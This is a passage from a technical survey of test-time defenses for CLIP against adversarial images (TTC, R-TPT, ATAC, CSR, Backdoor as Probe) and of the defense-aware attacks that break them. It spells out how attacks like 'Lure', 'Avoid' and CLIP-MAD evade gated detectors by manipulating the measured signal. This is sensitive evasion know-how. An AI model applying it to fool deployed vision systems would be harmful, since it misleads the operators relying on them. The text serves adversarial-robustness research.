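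In Su and Balogh's tests, which used PGD to generate attacks against CLIP without the defense, TTC raised average accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 19.7% with a budget of 4/255, and from 3.2% to 38.0% with 1/255. TTC's gate sometimes turns on the counterattack for clean images, which damages them. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the version for the 4/255 budget reduced clean accuracy from 87.4% to 64.7%. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also criticizes the gate because it can only switch the counterattack on or off, however badly the attack has corrupted the image.

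### Tuning the prompt

Another group of defenses changes the text instead of the image. The text encoder receives a description as a sequence of vectors, and a defender can adjust the vectors for "a photo of a" by gradient descent while leaving the class name alone. In R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning), which Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, this works roughly as follows:

1. Make 64 altered views of the image and find the ones with low-entropy predictions.
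2. Take one optimizer step on the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of these predictions.
3. Classify the views with the new prompt and combine the results, giving more weight to views whose features have close neighbours among the other views.

The earlier method that R-TPT builds on lowers the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ over $N$ views. That quantity has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i)+\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

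The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual views, and the second measures how much they disagree. Suppose one view gives a dog 90% and a cat 10%, and another view gives the reverse. Each view has an entropy of 0.33, but the entropy of their average is 0.69, so disagreement makes up more than half of the quantity to be reduced. Forcing the views to agree is risky when an attack has corrupted some of them, because they may settle on the wrong class. R-TPT lowers only the individual entropies and handles disagreement through the weights in step 3.

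As with Dent, entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct. Su and Balogh add that the weights may not help either, since the features of misclassified views can lie close together. R-TPT nevertheless did better than TTC in their tests, with 33.1% accuracy at 4/255 and 50.7% at 1/255, but it took about 250 times as long as CLIP alone, compared with about six times for TTC.

TAPT, a related defense, tunes prompts for both the text and image encoders. It lowers the entropy over several views and keeps the feature distribution close to a reference. *TAPT* (2024) notes that an attacker can run PGD or AutoAttack directly on the image encoder of a model like CLIP. Such an attack doesn't account for the tuning.

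### ATAC and accuracy above the clean level

Su and Balogh's own defense, ATAC, leaves both the image and the prompt unchanged and corrects the embedding. It makes five altered views of the image (one mirrored and four rotated) and computes the shift $d_i=f(x_i)-f(x)$ from the original embedding to that of each view. If the shifts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity to their mean $\bar d$ above 0.85, the defense replaces the embedding with

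$$f(x)+7\,\bar d .$$

ATAC is based on the idea that rotating or mirroring an attacked image undoes a little of the attack, so the embeddings of the altered copies all move back towards the correct class. ATAC moves the image's embedding seven times as far in the same direction. (The paper prints $d_i$ with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit this explanation and is probably a misprint.) The defense uses no gradient descent and takes about five times as long as CLIP alone.

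Su and Balogh reported an average accuracy of 80.9% for ATAC under PGD with a budget of 4/255, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT. But ATAC's accuracy on clean images was only 60.2%. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the clean image. So at least 20.7 points of the 80.9% come from images that ATAC misclassifies without an attack. On Country211, a dataset of photographs labeled by country, accuracy was 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones.

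A one-dimensional example shows how an attack can help the defender. Suppose positive embeddings belong to the correct class, and altering an image undoes a fifth of any attack on it.

| Clean embedding | After the attack | Average of the views | After ATAC's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| −1 | −6 | −5 | 1 |
| −1 | −11 | −9 | 3 |

CLIP misclassifies the image in the last two rows even without an attack. PGD uses the correct label to push the image directly away from the correct class. ATAC reverses the push and overshoots, so a stronger attack improves ATAC's result.

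Su and Balogh recognized this effect and tested it on six datasets by varying how much the attack relies on the correct label. They computed all the attacks on CLIP alone:

| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD, stopping at the first mistake | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD that moves the embedding without using a label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
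| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

An attack that can change every colour value by up to half its range reduces ATAC's accuracy less than one limited to 4 levels. The ordinary targeted attack in the last row uses no knowledge of ATAC, yet it removes more than half of the accuracy that remained under untargeted PGD.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found the same inflation in Defend-CLIP, a defense by Brahma and Biswas that uses random noise. Counting only images that CLIP classifies correctly before the attack gave a lower accuracy than the usual scoring across 12 pooled datasets. The inflation was largest on datasets where CLIP makes many mistakes, because a defense has more wrong answers to correct by accident. The paper therefore evaluates the ReACT-CLIP defense and its competitors by attacking only images that CLIP gets right.

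### Attackers who don't know about the defense

Many of these figures come from tests in which the attacker has access to CLIP but not to the defense. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, test an improved gate against the same kind of attacker. They found that the signal behind TTC's gate reverses as the noise gets stronger. The embeddings of attacked images move slightly less than those of clean images under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. The paper's "drift gating" adds strong noise to a copy of the image and runs a defense such as TTC or R-TPT only if the embedding moves far.

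The gate was tested on eight datasets with closely related classes, against 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. It raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.8% to 73.2% for R-TPT. Adding noise of up to 48 levels to every image, with no gate or other defense, scored 63.0%, only 2.7 points below TTC without the gate. The clear difference between clean and attacked images largely disappears when CLIP has been adversarially trained.

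Malik and colleagues compute the attacks on CLIP's own scores or features, without including the gate or the defense behind it. There is a reasonable case for assuming that attackers don't know about the defense. CLIP's weights are public, and many systems use it unchanged for tasks such as image search and object detection. Someone who wants to fool many of these systems may prepare images on CLIP once, without knowing what each operator has added. Resisting such images is useful, and a defense that needs no training is an easy way to do it.

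The objection to assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defense is that any defense relying on secrecy works only until the attacker learns what it does, and designers publish their methods. The assumption also biases comparisons with fine-tuned models. If an evaluator attacks a fine-tuned model directly, but attacks only the undefended CLIP when testing a test-time defense, the defense gets an easier test.

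Results also vary a lot among attacks that ignore the defense. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind DiffPure, tested TTC and other defenses with a budget of 4/255 in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*. The table gives averages for six datasets of general objects and, in the last column, for four datasets with closely related classes (pets, flowers, food and cars). FARE is an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, and CSR is the group's own defense.

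| Model or defense | Clean, general | PGD, general | AutoAttack, general | AutoAttack, related classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 73.3% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| R-TPT | 78.5% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| CSR | 78.7% | 78.0% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| FARE | 66.6% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 55.2% |

TTC loses almost all of its robustness under AutoAttack. The baselines Hedge Defense and Anti-Adversary ended at 0.1% and 2.7% accuracy on the general datasets.

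The FARE row suggests that these were transfer attacks. AutoAttack lowered FARE's accuracy on the general datasets by only 1.2 points, which would be an unusually small drop for a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues saw a similarly small drop when they attacked a robust network with images computed on an ordinary one. In another test, with PGD at 1/255, TeCoA, another fine-tuned CLIP, was more accurate on attacked photographs of aircraft (7.9%) than on clean ones (5.2%). Nie and colleagues also define the attack as maximizing CLIP's own loss. If they computed every attack on the original CLIP, TTC failed against attacks that didn't take it into account, and the results for R-TPT and CSR are weak evidence of how those defenses would perform against attacks designed with them in mind.

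CSR (contrastive spectral rectification) tries to give the counterattack a better direction than TTC does. It blurs the image with a filter that removes fine detail and compares the embeddings of the original and the blurred copy. A cosine similarity of 0.85 or more counts as clean. Otherwise, the defense takes three gradient steps to find a change $\delta$ that maximizes

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{blur}})\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big),$$

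which brings the embedding closer to that of the blurred copy and moves it away from the attacked one. This works if the attack depends on fine detail. Nie and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong reason to use fine detail, since a perturbation limited to coarse patterns needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as one of 2/255 in fine detail.

The CSR paper tests an attack that breaks the assumption by adjusting the colours of the whole image along smooth curves, so the change survives the blur. Under this attack, CSR kept 3.7% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for undefended CLIP and 6.4% for TTC. The attack doesn't obey the usual limit on each colour value, so the result doesn't show what an attacker who knows about CSR could achieve within 4/255.

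### Attacks that include the defense

Su and Balogh built defense-aware attacks against both ATAC and TTC. ATAC's gate has no useful gradient, because it switches the correction on or off at a threshold. The attacker can replace the switch with a smooth one,

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(\tau-0.85)}},$$

where $\tau$ now stands for the agreement between ATAC's shifts. At an agreement of 0.80 this applies 12% of the correction, and at 0.90 it applies 88%. The whole defense is then differentiable, and ten steps of PGD can follow either of two strategies:

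- **Lure** raises the loss after the correction while also raising $\tau$. The gate opens, and the corrected embedding is wrong.
- **Avoid** raises the loss of plain CLIP while lowering $\tau$, so that the gate stays closed and nothing corrects the mistake.

The next table covers six datasets with a budget of 4/255. It also includes two fine-tuned models, TeCoA and PMG-AFT, for comparison. Their averages over the same datasets are calculated from Su and Balogh's results, and their large drops suggest that they were attacked directly.

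| Model or defense | Clean | PGD on the model without a test-time defense | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | 0.0% | – | – |
| TTC | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 76.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| TeCoA | 32.5% | 6.8% | – | – |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1% | 7.6% | – | – |

ATAC loses more than nine tenths of its apparent robustness and ends up level with the two fine-tuned models. It keeps far more clean accuracy than they do, which is an advantage if the 7.2% is accurate, but an attack stronger than this ten-step one might lower that figure further. The two defense-aware results for TTC came from a version whose counterattack had half the usual budget, so the settings may explain part of its drop.

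Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining robustness nontrivial. They also count it as a benefit that attacking ATAC takes longer than attacking TTC, about 0.65 seconds per image compared with 0.15, though neither delay would stop an attacker.

*Backdoor as Probe*, a defense released in September 2026, changes CLIP's weights once before deployment. A backdoor is normally a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, so that a certain trigger causes a certain output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, plant one that an adversarial perturbation should trigger. They attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs and record how the activations in one layer of the image encoder change. From the average change they derive a trigger direction $t$, favouring directions in which clean images vary little. They then choose an output direction $y$, also one that clean images hardly use, and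 edit the layer's weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}.$$

Activations along $t$ now add an output along $y$. With the designers' settings, a component of 0.1 along $t$ adds 0.8 to the output, and a component of 0.5 adds 4. The defense flags an image as suspicious if the total response is 1.93 or more. It then takes two gradient steps away from the current embedding, as TTC does, and a third towards activations typical of clean images.

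Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, average accuracy on 16 datasets rose from 1.0% to 52.3%. Wang and colleagues define the attack to maximize the loss of the original CLIP, so this result probably describes an attacker who doesn't know about the edit. For an attacker who does know, the gate is an obvious target because it depends on a single direction in a single layer, and the attack can include a penalty for activating it.

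### CLIP-MAD and the shared measurement

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) re-evaluated six recent test-time defenses for CLIP. All six failed under basic defense-aware attacks, and their published robustness figures were substantially too high. The study traces the failures to a common design. Each defense measures something about the image that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses that measurement to decide whether to keep or alter CLIP's prediction.

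The gated defenses described above all fit this pattern:

| Defense | Measurement | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | Movement of the embedding under weak noise | Small |
| Drift gating | Movement of the embedding under strong noise | Large |
| ATAC | Agreement between the shifts of altered views | High |
| CSR | Similarity to a blurred copy | Low |
| Backdoor as Probe | Response of the planted direction | High |

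Write $m(x)$ for the measurement, scaled so that high values indicate an attack, $F$ for plain CLIP and $G$ for the altered prediction. The defended model is

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}F(x) & \text{if } m(x)\leq\tau,\\ G(x) & \text{if } m(x)>\tau.\end{cases}$$

When the measurement is below the threshold $\tau$, the gate leaves the defense off and the attacker faces only plain CLIP, which has almost no robustness. The threshold was set using images from ordinary attacks, which were not designed to keep the measurement low.

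For example, suppose a gate alters predictions when the measurement is above 0.85. PGD finds a perturbation with a loss of 9 and a measurement of 0.95, and the defense corrects the mistake. Another perturbation within the same budget has a loss of 3 and a measurement of 0.70. It also causes CLIP to misclassify the image, but the gate leaves the prediction unchanged. PGD would not return this perturbation because it only maximizes the loss.

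The study introduces an attack on the measurement, called CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference). It widens the range of adversarial images beyond those the defense was designed to recognize, so the measurement no longer reliably separates them from clean ones. It does this without computing the full gradient of the defense, which saves a lot of computation when $G$ involves its own optimization. Evaluators can also combine it with existing attacks to strengthen them. In experiments on 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduced the robustness of a variety of test-time defenses.

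Evading the gate isn't always the most effective attack. Against ATAC, Avoid, which tries to evade the gate, left 24.3% accuracy, while Lure left only 7.2%. Su and Balogh explain that raising the loss of the correct class tends to make the shifts of the altered views agree, and the gate tests for this agreement. Their attacks towards a chosen wrong class were harder for ATAC to correct, so a version of Avoid that targets a wrong class might lower accuracy further than theirs did.

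The evidence against TTC is the strongest because two other groups, using different attacks, reduced its average accuracy to 1.3% or less, though both were proposing competing defenses. ATAC's designers reported its 7.2% themselves. CSR and *Backdoor as Probe* come from the same institute and share four authors, and the designers of the two defenses reported all the accuracies given here for them.
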